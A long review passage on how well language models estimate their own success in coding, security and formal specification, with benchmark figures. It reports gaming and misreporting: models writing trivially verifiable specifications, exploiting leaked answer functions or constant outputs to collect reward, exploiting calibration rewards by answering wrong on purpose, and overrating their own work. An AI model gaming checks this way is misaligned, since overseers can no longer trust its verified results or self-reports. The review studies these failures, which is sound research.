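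The bug-hunting prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 0.11 for working patches and 0.12 for failing ones, so it only made the reviewer more pessimistic. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug hunting. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so most of the rescaled estimates were probably close to the 35% base rate. The prompt lowered Gemini's estimates by 0.05 for working patches and 0.18 for failing ones, and Claude's by 0.08 and 0.16. The larger drops for failing patches suggest that the prompt helped both models tell the two apart, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

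Bug hunting costs more, at $0.52 per patch against $0.23, but unlike rescaling it needs no labelled patches. The list of suspected bugs may also be more useful than the stated confidence, because an engineer can check each bug. A reviewer looking for edge cases in the relief-valve function might well ask what happens when the pressure dips for 50 ms.

Agreement among several models did not make their forecasts reliable. All three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models reviewed the work for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

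### Judges

Kaddour and colleagues tested on 25 tasks whether a judge from another developer is more reliable, as it should be if models favour their own work. Both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's patches higher. GPT's average estimate was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 91% for GPT's patches and 72% for its own. GPT solved more of the 100 tasks, so both judges may have been responding to better patches. Every average was far too high, so changing the judge did not remove the overconfidence.

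Judges can still help choose among attempts. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had different models score 32 attempts by the small model Qwen3.5-9B at each of 100 command-line tasks. A randomly chosen attempt passed 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have chosen a passing attempt 85% of the time. The attempts that GLM-5.2, a leading open model, scored highest passed 64.6% of the time, compared with 54.2% for those that Qwen3.5-9B scored highest. On one task from a second benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of the 32 attempts successful when only one was.

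According to the review of earlier work in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), judges that reason before answering do better on code, but the same judge can give different verdicts on repeated runs, and rewording the prompt can reverse a verdict. Judges that run the code and judges that only read it tend to catch different errors, so they work best together. One judge was right only 55.4% of the time when checking security patches designed to deceive it.

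People's stated confidence has similar limits. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with a coding agent whose output sometimes contained hidden defects, then rated their confidence in the final solution from 1 to 5. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. Time spent was a better sign, since they took nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught the defect. A reviewer's stated confidence is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is justified.

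### Stated confidence in security

Siddiq and colleagues studied whether models can identify when their own code is insecure. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next, all well behind current models. The three models wrote 36,000 programs at six temperatures for Python tasks that cover 45 kinds of security weakness. A program counted as secure only if it passed its functional tests and resisted the benchmark's attacks. Between 5 and 17% of programs did both, depending on the model and temperature.

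Of the four confidence scores compared, average token probability was the worst, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.80 for the two models that provided it. The percentage a model stated had an ECE of 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.25 for Gemini and 0.41 for Qwen, and temperature made little difference.

The third score came from asking the model to list possible weaknesses before giving its percentage. For GPT-4o-mini, ECE fell from 0.55 at a temperature of zero to about 0.07 at high temperatures, mostly because the estimates dropped towards the base rate. At a temperature of 1, the Brier score was 0.12, which is worse than the 0.107 the model would have scored by stating the base rate of 12.2% every time.

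The fourth score was the share of a task's 20 programs that passed the security checks. Its ECE was 0.00 only because the calculation used the same verdicts that the score was supposed to predict. The score is no use in practice, because a team can compute it only by running the security checks on every program, which already shows which ones are secure.

The wording of the question may have made the stated percentages look worse than they were. The prompt told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but any code that failed them counted as insecure. Only about 36% of GPT-4o-mini's programs passed. When Siddiq and colleagues kept only working programs, ECE fell to 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen, and to 0.15 for Gemini. Running functional tests first is therefore an easy way to improve calibration, although it discarded between 46% and 86% of the programs.

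The study then tested the models on 125 tasks in real repositories in C, Java, PHP and Python. The model received a description of a known vulnerability and parts of the project, and had to write a patch. The main measure was false trust, the share of all outputs that were insecure but had a confidence score of at least 0.8. It rose from 16.9% on isolated functions to 83.2% on repositories for GPT-4o-mini, from 9.6% to 70.1% for Gemini, and from 9.0% to 73.9% for Qwen. Since 16.4% of GPT-4o-mini's patches were secure, nearly all of its insecure patches must have scored 0.8 or more.

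The size of the increase is less certain. Elsewhere, the paper reports 33.9% false trust for GPT-4o-mini on isolated functions, twice the figure in the comparison. Many patches also counted as insecure because they stopped the project from compiling. In the paper's breakdown, these failed builds account for 82% of the rise in GPT-4o-mini's ECE. Among patches that built, its ECE was 0.50, only slightly above the 0.46 for isolated functions. A compiler would have caught most of what made the repository results worse. But Gemini's ECE was still 0.52 among patches that built, twice its value on isolated functions.

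Siddiq and colleagues also tried using confidence to guide repair. They rescaled the scores using half of the Python tasks. On the other half, they sent every program scoring below 0.5 back to the model for repair, up to three times. The repairs made only 0 to 2.4% of the flagged programs secure. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen also broke about 70% of the programs that had worked. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of secure programs fell from 6.9% to 3.7%.

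No model fixed any flaw that required replacing a dangerous function, such as Python's `pickle`, which can run hidden code when it loads a file. The models usually kept the call and added superficial checks around it. When a new prompt explicitly allowed them to replace the function, GPT-4o-mini removed 35% of these flaws, but only 4.6% of its programs were both secure and working. In a separate experiment, showing the models examples of secure code removed 61 to 65% of the flaws, but at most 3.3% of the programs were both secure and working. GPT-4o-mini's main failure there was a missing line break at the end of the output. A confidence score can show which code needs attention, but that is of limited use if the same model can't fix it.

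### Models released since summer 2026

The newer evidence on engineering tasks is more limited but suggests that overconfidence persists. Suvarna and colleagues asked models to forecast their own success on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2's forecasts were too high by an average of 13 and 15 percentage points. Two models with 9 billion parameters overestimated by more, 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none.

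In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had coding agents rewrite whole programs from scratch, given only a compiled version and its documentation. The agents then rated their own work from 0 to 100, and hidden tests gave the real score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average, and their ratings had little relation to the results. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, scoring some programs in the mid-90s when they passed less than half of the tests.

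Claude Opus 5, by contrast, mostly rated itself more than 10 points too low. This could be real caution, but its programs passed 96.8% of the tests on average, which left almost no room to overrate them. In a rare case where it did badly, a rewrite of the PHP language, both it and Sol guessed about 70 when their real scores were 7 and 14.5. The prompt was also just "How well did you do?" with no explanation of the scale, so a rating of 86 may not have meant 86% of the tests. The paper tests the newer Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra only on their sense of time.

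GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings were similarly high when it answered questions by searching through documents. In one condition of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the model gave 118 of 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%, and 81% of those were right. Four of the other five answers were wrong, so low confidence was a useful warning, but 22 of the 26 wrong answers had a confidence of at least 90%. Fable 5's ratings were more spread out.

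A team that records which agents solve which tasks can forecast success without relying on the model's stated confidence. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses such records to estimate an agent's ability and a task's difficulty, much as exam boards do for students and questions. It can then predict the agent's chance of success on new tasks.

### Evidence from mathematics and multiple-choice questions

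In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that uses calculus to study shapes, and estimate its probability of resolving each one. It was told to pick only problems with an estimate of at least 50%. After the researchers removed problems that were badly stated or already solved by others, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and its skill score was about −2.8.

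The ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a forecast of at least 75%, and five of the other 70. But with only nine successes, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.91 for the AUROC.

The way the model chose the problems probably exaggerates its overconfidence. If it overestimates its chances on some problems and underestimates them on others, the problems it rates above 50% will include more than their share of overestimates. An engineering team usually gives a model whatever tasks the project needs, so the model wouldn't select its own problems. Solving nine open problems is impressive, and few engineering tasks are that hard. The study is more relevant to long proofs in formal verification, where a model may mistake a promising first step for a solution. Khaitan and colleagues saw this repeatedly, including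 on a problem the model had rated at 90%.

Results on multiple-choice questions are more favourable. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was one of the newest.

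A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, nearly the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The similar scores are misleading because the volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, while Gemini answered 82.7% correctly. Relative to those base rates, the volunteer's skill was about 0.50 and Gemini's was about 0.28.

These results are weak evidence about how well a model can review a program. A quarter of the questions are unknowable by design, and recognising them is much easier than spotting a wrong comparison in 107 lines of code. The arithmetic questions are the most similar to program review, because one slip in several steps gives a plausible wrong answer. But each question has four options and one right answer, whereas a program can fail on inputs that nobody has listed. Good calibration on these questions shows that a model can use the probability scale sensibly,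 but doesn't show that it can detect errors in its own code.

### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Developers can also train models to state better probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts with the highest rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on correctness, the model has no reason to state its confidence honestly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues that subtracts a Brier penalty. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

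R = y − (c − y)²

If the answer has a true probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

E[R] = p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero only when c equals p, so the model scores best by stating its actual probability of being correct. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The first term grows with p, so the model also scores higher when it is more likely to be right.

Some proper scoring rules, when added to a reward for correctness, can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the penalty were logarithmic, −ln c for a correct answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A model with an even chance of being right would expect 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 if it stated its confidence honestly, but would get exactly 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of zero. The Brier penalty avoids this at the weight used above. At twice that weight,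 the expected reward for an honest answer would be p(2p − 1), which is negative for any p between 0 and 0.5, so a deliberately wrong answer would again score higher. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models exploit such rewards on practical datasets.

A second problem is that reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model outputs. A model that almost never outputs 0.3 gets almost no training on when 0.3 would be right. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each value shrinks proportionally as the model outputs that value less often. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly moved its estimates among a few values it used often.

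The remedy is to use supervised training beforehand to teach the model to copy target confidences. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer's target is halfway between the share of answers that were right and that answer's own label, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The average target is 0.4, the true success rate. Training uses equal numbers of answers for each target value, so it covers the whole scale. The model learns to copy the reasoning only from correct answers. The table shows averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight general benchmarks, which consist mostly of factual questions and differ from the training data.

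| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, ECE | Mathematics, AUROC | General, ECE | General, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Supervised targets only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Supervised targets, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The combination worked best and did not reduce accuracy. But all of the methods did worse outside mathematics. There, training on supervised targets alone produced a worse ranking than no training, which ECE alone would not have shown.

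A Brier reward may not be essential. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards based on coverage at chosen levels of risk and reports that, with these in place, removing the Brier reward had little effect or helped.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents by scoring their confidence at every step against the final outcome. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way on simulated household tasks cut ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, the same weakness that Campos and colleagues found in probes. In experiments on recorded runs, training also made the model so certain of its tokens that their entropy, previously a fair predictor of success, became misleading, with an AUROC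 of 0.40 in one text game and 0.43 in a simulated shop.

All these results come from small models, and none involve code or specifications. For training on engineering work, the correctness labels would probably come from tests, so the model would also learn to be confident in faulty work that passes the tests.

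## Faithfulness of a formal specification to its requirement

A formal specification is faithful if it allows exactly the behaviour that the requirement allows. A verifier never receives the requirement, so its proof can be valid even when the specification is wrong. Tests can check generated code independently, but *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that a generated specification has no ground truth except what the user had in mind.

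### Four kinds of unfaithful specification

Let R be the set of input-output pairs that the requirement allows, and S the set that the specification allows. For the relief valve, an input is a pressure trace and an output is the valve's position over time. A faithful specification has S = R, which Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, split into two conditions:

Soundness: S ⊆ R

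Completeness: R ⊆ S

A specification is unsound if it accepts some wrong behaviour, so that a faulty program can pass, and incomplete if it rejects some right behaviour, so that a correct program can fail. *Intent Formalization* uses "completeness" for the ability to reject altered outputs, which is closer to soundness as defined here.

The table lists four incorrect ways to formalize the relief valve requirement. The variable `ticks_above` is the counter in the C function, and it stops counting at 20.

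| Failure | Formula | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: allows behaviour the requirement forbids | `always (valve_open or valve_closed)` | True of every program, so a proof rules out no fault |
| Vacuous: true only because its condition never occurs | `always (ticks_above > 20 implies valve_open)` | The counter never exceeds 20, so a valve that never opens also passes |
| Over-strong: forbids behaviour the requirement allows | `always (pressure > 8 implies valve_open)` | A correct program that waits 200 ms fails |
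| Implementation-misled: copies a fault from the program | `always (ticks_above >= 25 implies valve_open)`, written from a faulty program that counts to 25 | The faulty program passes, although its valve opens 50 ms late |

Software specifications usually have a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines acceptable results. A postcondition that is too strong makes correct programs fail verification, while a precondition that is too strong lets faulty programs pass. For example, if a valve must open above 8 bar but the precondition is "pressure is at most 8 bar", a verifier can prove a program that never opens the valve, because the proof excludes every case in which it should open. The precondition `false` excludes all inputs, so every program passes. *Spec-Harness* (2026) therefore assesses preconditions and postconditions separately.

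### Specifications written for wrong programs

Let R be the set of outputs the requirement allows for a given input, and S the set the specification allows. A wrong program gives an output outside R for some valid input. If the specification is faithful, S = R, so that output is also outside S and the proof must fail. A successful proof of a wrong program therefore shows that the specification is unfaithful. A failed proof doesn't show that the specification is faithful, because over-strong specifications also fail. Proofs can also fail for good specifications that are too hard to prove.

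*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this fact to test models on 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems. 500 of the programs were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, with extended reasoning turned off, received the requirement and a program without being told whether the program was correct. They wrote specifications in ACSL, a specification language for C, and the verifier Frama-C tried to prove that each program met its specification. A timeout after 30 seconds counted as a failure.

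For the wrong programs, the researchers also turned each specification into checks that run with the program, and ran up to 40 tests. If Frama-C failed to prove the program, they called the specification correct when it accepted fewer than 60% of the runs with wrong answers, and wrong otherwise. If Frama-C proved the program, they called the specification weak when it accepted at least 60% of the runs with wrong answers and rejected at most 10% of those with right answers, and misled otherwise. "Other" covers specifications the method couldn't classify, for example because too many runs timed out. The limit for "correct" is lenient, because a specification can meet it while accepting more than half of the wrong answers.

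| Specifications for 903 wrong programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid ACSL | 413 | 176 | 390 |
| Correct | 222 (25%) | 235 (26%) | 219 (24%) |
| Wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Other | 82 | 303 | 116 |

GPT-5.5 wrote far more valid ACSL than the other two models but hardly any more correct specifications. It tended to write complex specifications that the checks couldn't handle, so some of its 303 unclassified specifications may be faithful.

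The misled and weak specifications are the dangerous ones, because Frama-C proved a wrong program against each of them. This happened for 9.2% of the wrong programs with GPT-5.4-mini, 3.7% with GPT-5.5 and 7.6% with DeepSeek-v4-pro. Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for every model, so copying the program's fault seems to be a bigger problem than requiring too little.

The split between misled and weak specifications is less certain than their total. A specification that exactly reproduced a program's faulty behaviour would accept all of that program's runs, so the rule would classify it as weak rather than misled. When people sorted 150 specifications by hand, they labelled 48 misled and 27 weak, close to the rule's 45 and 30. Agreement on individual specifications was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 to 0.57 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

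The rates of wrong acceptance are also low largely because it is hard to prove any program, right or wrong. Among the 72 wrong programs with no branches, Frama-C proved 29 with GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, 22 with DeepSeek's and 9 with GPT-5.5's. Among the 307 wrong programs with nested loops, it proved 4, 1 and 0, in the same order. But it also proved almost none of the 172 correct programs with nested loops (0, 1 and 5). Better provers could therefore let more wrong programs pass, unless the specifications also improve.

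### How much a proof was worth

Comparing the correct and wrong programs shows how much a proof should raise an engineer's confidence. In this benchmark, 36% of programs were correct. The last column is for HoarePrompt, a method in which a model describes in English what is true at each point in the program and then judges whether the program meets the requirement. The percentages are calculated from the paper's results.

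| Model | Correct programs proved | Wrong programs proved | Share of proved programs that were correct | Share of programs accepted by HoarePrompt that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 | 83 of 903 | 47% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 | 33 of 903 | 79% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 of 500 | 69 of 903 | 53% | 64% |

More than half of the programs that Frama-C proved against GPT-5.4-mini's specifications were wrong. For all three models, HoarePrompt's informal verdict was better evidence that a program was correct than a machine-checked proof. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt also accepted 87.5% of correct programs, compared with 25.2% for the proofs. It used about 57,000 tokens per program with GPT-5.5, compared with 13,000 for the proofs, so Wang and colleagues ran it on only 557 programs, with nearly the same share of correct programs as the larger set used for the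 proofs.

The paper's comparison understates the formal method's performance. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct programs accepted and the share of wrong programs rejected. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt scored 0.91 and the formal method 0.26, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. But that calculation treats a wrong program as accepted unless its specification was classified as correct, even if the specification was invalid and Frama-C proved nothing. Counting only proofs as acceptances gives the formal method 0.61, better than guessing but well below HoarePrompt. A proof also gives an engineer a formula to compare with the requirement.

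Wang and colleagues tried to improve the specifications with a workflow called RULER. The model first works out the conditions from the requirement alone, then writes a full specification and revises it using Frama-C's messages. A model acting as judge decides when to stop and may accept a specification whose proof fails. Across the three models, RULER raised the number of correct programs proved from 277 to 364 out of 1,500 attempts. For wrong programs, it raised the number of correct specifications from 676 to 799 out of 2,709.

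The revision rounds accounted for most of the gain, but they didn't help GPT-5.5 on wrong programs, where it wrote 256 correct specifications without revision and 251 with it. A failed proof of a correct program is a useful sign that the specification needs work. If the program is wrong, the proof may fail because the specification is faithful, and further revision can bring the specification closer to the program's faulty behaviour.

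### Testing specifications for soundness and completeness

Another way to judge a specification is to test it on examples of right and wrong behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues tested specifications that models wrote for 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces. The specifications were written for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. The completeness tests were valid inputs and correct outputs, which the specification should accept. Most of the soundness tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants submit to break each other's solutions after those solutions have passed the official tests. The precondition should reject any hack that the site rejects as invalid, and the postcondition should reject any wrong answer that a hack causes a solution to give.

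The models worked as agents that could run Verus and try their specifications on three sample completeness tests. They saw no soundness tests.

| Model | Passed all completeness tests | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

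About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted everything correct also accepted something incorrect. Newer models have since replaced all six models tested, and the three open models in the lower half of the table lost many points because their specifications didn't compile. The more lasting result may be that writing a specification is a separate skill from writing the program. Of 187 sampled problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a wrong specification, it solved 153 correctly in Python. It also judged its own specifications poorly, approving 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

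*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems in the proof assistant Rocq. Many Rocq specifications cannot be run, so a model had to prove that each one accepted the right outputs. A specification failed if the model could prove it accepted a wrong output. Scores ranged from 1.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

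These scores depend heavily on the prover. Gemini 3 Pro Preview also wrote the proofs, and it could complete them for only 30% of the specifications that human experts had written and reviewed. Its own score of 28% is therefore close to the highest one could expect on this test. Yang and colleagues stress that a proof may fail because of either the specification or the prover.

Unlike Agarwal and colleagues, they also found no unsound specifications among those that accepted all the right outputs. The tests probably explain much of the difference. HumanEval problems are simple, and the ten wrong outputs per problem came from automatic changes to a correct program, whereas hacks come from people looking for the edge cases that a plausible solution misses.

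Models are worse at formalising false statements than true ones. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) had models translate English statements about Java methods into formal assertions. The first translation by gpt-oss matched the reference for 85% of 416 true statements but only 55% of 66 deliberately false ones. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the figures were 75% and 17%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 89% and 91% on a sample of the true statements. Liu and colleagues suggest that models are biased towards assertions that look valid. This bias matters in verification because, when a program violates a requirement, the requirement is a false statement about that program.

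Contest problems are stated more precisely than most engineering requirements. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, long superseded, to write formal properties for 58 aerospace requirements from Lockheed Martin. In 46 cases (79%), the properties were logically equivalent to those an earlier team had written by hand. In another case, the earlier team had assumed that the aircraft's weight is above zero. The requirements document did not state this assumption and the model left it out, so its property was closer to the text but probably further from the intent.

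### Hardware assertions

A model can write assertions for a chip either before the register-transfer-level (RTL) code describing the chip exists or with access to that code. Zheng and colleagues describe this choice as a trade-off between independence and detail.

An assertion written from the specification alone cannot copy a mistake in the design. But a requirement such as "every request must get an acknowledgement within four clock cycles" doesn't identify the signals that carry the request and the acknowledgement, or the clock edge at which the count begins. A model that guesses these details wrongly will produce an assertion that fails on a correct design or checks the wrong thing. The RTL code supplies the names and the timing, but if a faulty design takes five cycles, the model may write "within five", and the assertion will pass despite the fault. Zheng and colleagues recommend using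 the RTL to settle such details without letting it override the specification.

*AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how useful assertions are when models write them from specifications. The benchmark has 83 open-source designs, including processors, encryption cores and memory controllers. The models wrote assertions from a cleaned-up specification of each design. A formal tool then tried to prove these assertions on a trusted version of the design, and the researchers applied the proved ones to 20 copies, each with one inserted bug. The table shows averages over three runs, except for the last column, which pools the assertions from all three.

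| Model | Valid syntax | Proved on the trusted design | Logic connected to the assertions | Logic needed for the proofs | Bugs caught | Bugs caught, runs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 55% | 66% | 23% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 73% | 62% | 22% | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 65% | 62% | 20% | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 59% | 59% | 17% | 9.2% | 15.3% |
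| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 78% | 44% | 55% | 13% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 38% | 37% | 9% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

Several of these models look capable when judged by valid syntax and successful proofs, but none caught more than 12% of the bugs in a typical run. The gap between the two middle columns helps explain why. An assertion can be connected to a large part of the design while its proof depends on only a few signals, so a bug elsewhere leaves it true. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The inserted bugs were small edits, such as a changed operator or a deleted branch, so these rates may not carry over to designers' own mistakes.

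In a second experiment, the model also received a version of the design with five bugs. The detailed results cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 12 of the designs. On some, including the PRESENT encryption core, this caught more bugs than giving the model the trusted design. On larger designs, such as the openMSP430 processor, it caught far fewer. Wu and colleagues suggest that bugs are harder to locate in a large design and that the model may then follow the faulty code instead of the specification. If so, this hardware problem is similar to that of the misled specifications that Frama-C accepted.

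### The verifier's verdict as a correctness label

"The verifier passed" is the easiest label to obtain for a confidence score on generated specifications, but it is badly misleading. If the verdict were used to score the faithfulness of the valid specifications that GPT-5.5 wrote for wrong programs, excluding unclassified ones, the 33 weak and misled specifications would score 1 and the rest 0. The AUROC would be 0.41, compared with 0.28 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.31 for DeepSeek-v4-pro. It could not exceed 0.5 because no faithful specification can pass on a wrong program. On these programs, a confidence score that learned to predict the label perfectly would rank the weak and misled specifications above the faithful ones.

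The label also favours the wrong specifications when the program is correct. Wang and colleagues describe a problem about counting the cells in a growing diamond shape, which the requirement defines step by step. Given the requirement and the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a step-by-step specification, and Frama-C couldn't complete the proof. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the code's formula, 2n(n−1)+1, into the specification, and the proof succeeded at once. Across all three models, Frama-C proved 22.7% of the correct programs when the models were given only the code, 18.5% when they were also given the requirement, and 9.3% when they were given the requirement and only the function's signature. A score trained on these verdicts would therefore be higher for specifications that ignore the requirement.

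The verdict also can't reliably be used to label the program correct or incorrect, and neither can the result of a weak test suite. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, a perfectly calibrated 0.9 chance of a successful proof would mean only a 46% chance that the program is correct with GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, and 74% with GPT-5.5's. These figures assume that the share of correct programs among proved programs, and the share among unproved ones, stay the same whatever the predicted chance of proof.

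A model trained by reinforcement learning can learn to change its output to suit the label. *Re:Form* (2025) rewarded a model for writing specifications that the Dafny verifier could prove for given code, and the model began to write weak ones that passed trivially. According to *SpecRL* (2026), a vacuous specification that verifies can receive a higher reward than a meaningful attempt that fails to verify, so *SpecRL* gives no reward for conditions such as `ensures true`. Zheng and colleagues see the same danger in systems that search for hardware assertions and select them mainly by whether a formal tool can prove them.

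Weak specifications can also corrupt the training of models that write programs. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for existing specifications. Its average reward on validation problems rose from 0.02 to 0.58. One of those problems, called Cowbell Packing, required only that the answer be at least zero, so the model returned 0 every time. In another, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan examined only five problems this closely, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. Tan then used another model's ratings to remove unfaithful, leaky and trivial tasks, which left 196 of the 677 problems from the original source. A new run on the filtered tasks, which also included problems from other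 sources, peaked at 0.25.

Labels based on both right and wrong behaviour avoid much of this problem. Amster's *claimcheck* (2026) contains 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements, with such labels drawn from execution, proofs or existing benchmarks. Agarwal and colleagues' results show why wrong behaviour matters, since a score calibrated only to their completeness tests would average 77% for GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications, but only 58% of those specifications passed all the tests. For the relief valve, someone would have to add the pulsing pressure trace in which the valve stays closed, and label it as behaviour that the specification must reject.

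## Measuring uncertainty in a generated specification

If a model formalizes the same requirement several times and the results disagree, an engineer can treat the disagreement as a warning before anyone attempts a proof. When the results are programs, the engineer can run them on test inputs and use semantic entropy to measure how much they disagree. Many specifications can't run, but software can analyse their structure or use a solver to check how two of them relate on every possible input.

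### Counting grammar rules

In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) looked for uncertainty in the structure of SMT-LIB programs. SMT-LIB is a standard format for giving logical formulas to solvers. Its grammar is a list of rules, each describing one way to build a kind of expression from smaller parts. For example, one rule might build a condition from "for every" and a simpler condition, while another might build one from a comparison.

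The model first writes many programs for the same question, and a parser works out which grammar rules each program uses. Software then counts how often the model chose each rule over the alternatives. For one kind of expression, A, the entropy of that choice is

H(A) = −Σ_r p(r) × log₂ p(r)

where p(r) is the share of choices that went to rule r. If the model uses one rule in 4 of 5 cases and another in the fifth, the entropy is −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2), or 0.72 bits. Two equally common rules would give 1 bit. Grammar entropy is the average of H(A) over all kinds of expression, weighted by how often each occurs.

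Ganguly and colleagues also add 1 to every count, so that a rule the model never used still gets a small probability. In the example, which has only two rules and five choices, this would raise the entropy from 0.72 to 0.86 bits. They sampled 100 programs per question, so the effect was probably smaller in their study.

Grammar entropy measures form, which only partly reflects meaning. "A implies B" and "not A, or B" are logically equivalent, but a model that alternates between them has a higher entropy. Conversely, valve formulas with delays of 200 ms and 250 ms would normally use the same grammar rules, so the entropy would not reflect the difference.

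### Results on four reasoning benchmarks

The study tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, all long superseded. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge. ProntoQA, ProofWriter and FOLIO ask whether a conclusion follows from stated premises. For each question, the researchers took five samples from the model and derived answers both directly from its plain text and by running its SMT-LIB programs through the solver Z3.

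Using the solver raised Flash Lite's accuracy on ProofWriter from 40.6% to 75.4%, but lowered o3-mini's on FOLIO from 94.5% to 50.0%. FOLIO tests logic, and the paper's introduction correctly attributes the 44.5-point loss to it, but the abstract attributes the loss to factual tasks. The largest loss, 55 points for DeepSeek-V3 on ProntoQA, was also on a logic benchmark, whereas the largest on StrategyQA was 23 points. Missing knowledge therefore can't be the main explanation. Some models were bad at translating into logic. On FOLIO, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash's programs accepted all 42 false conclusions.

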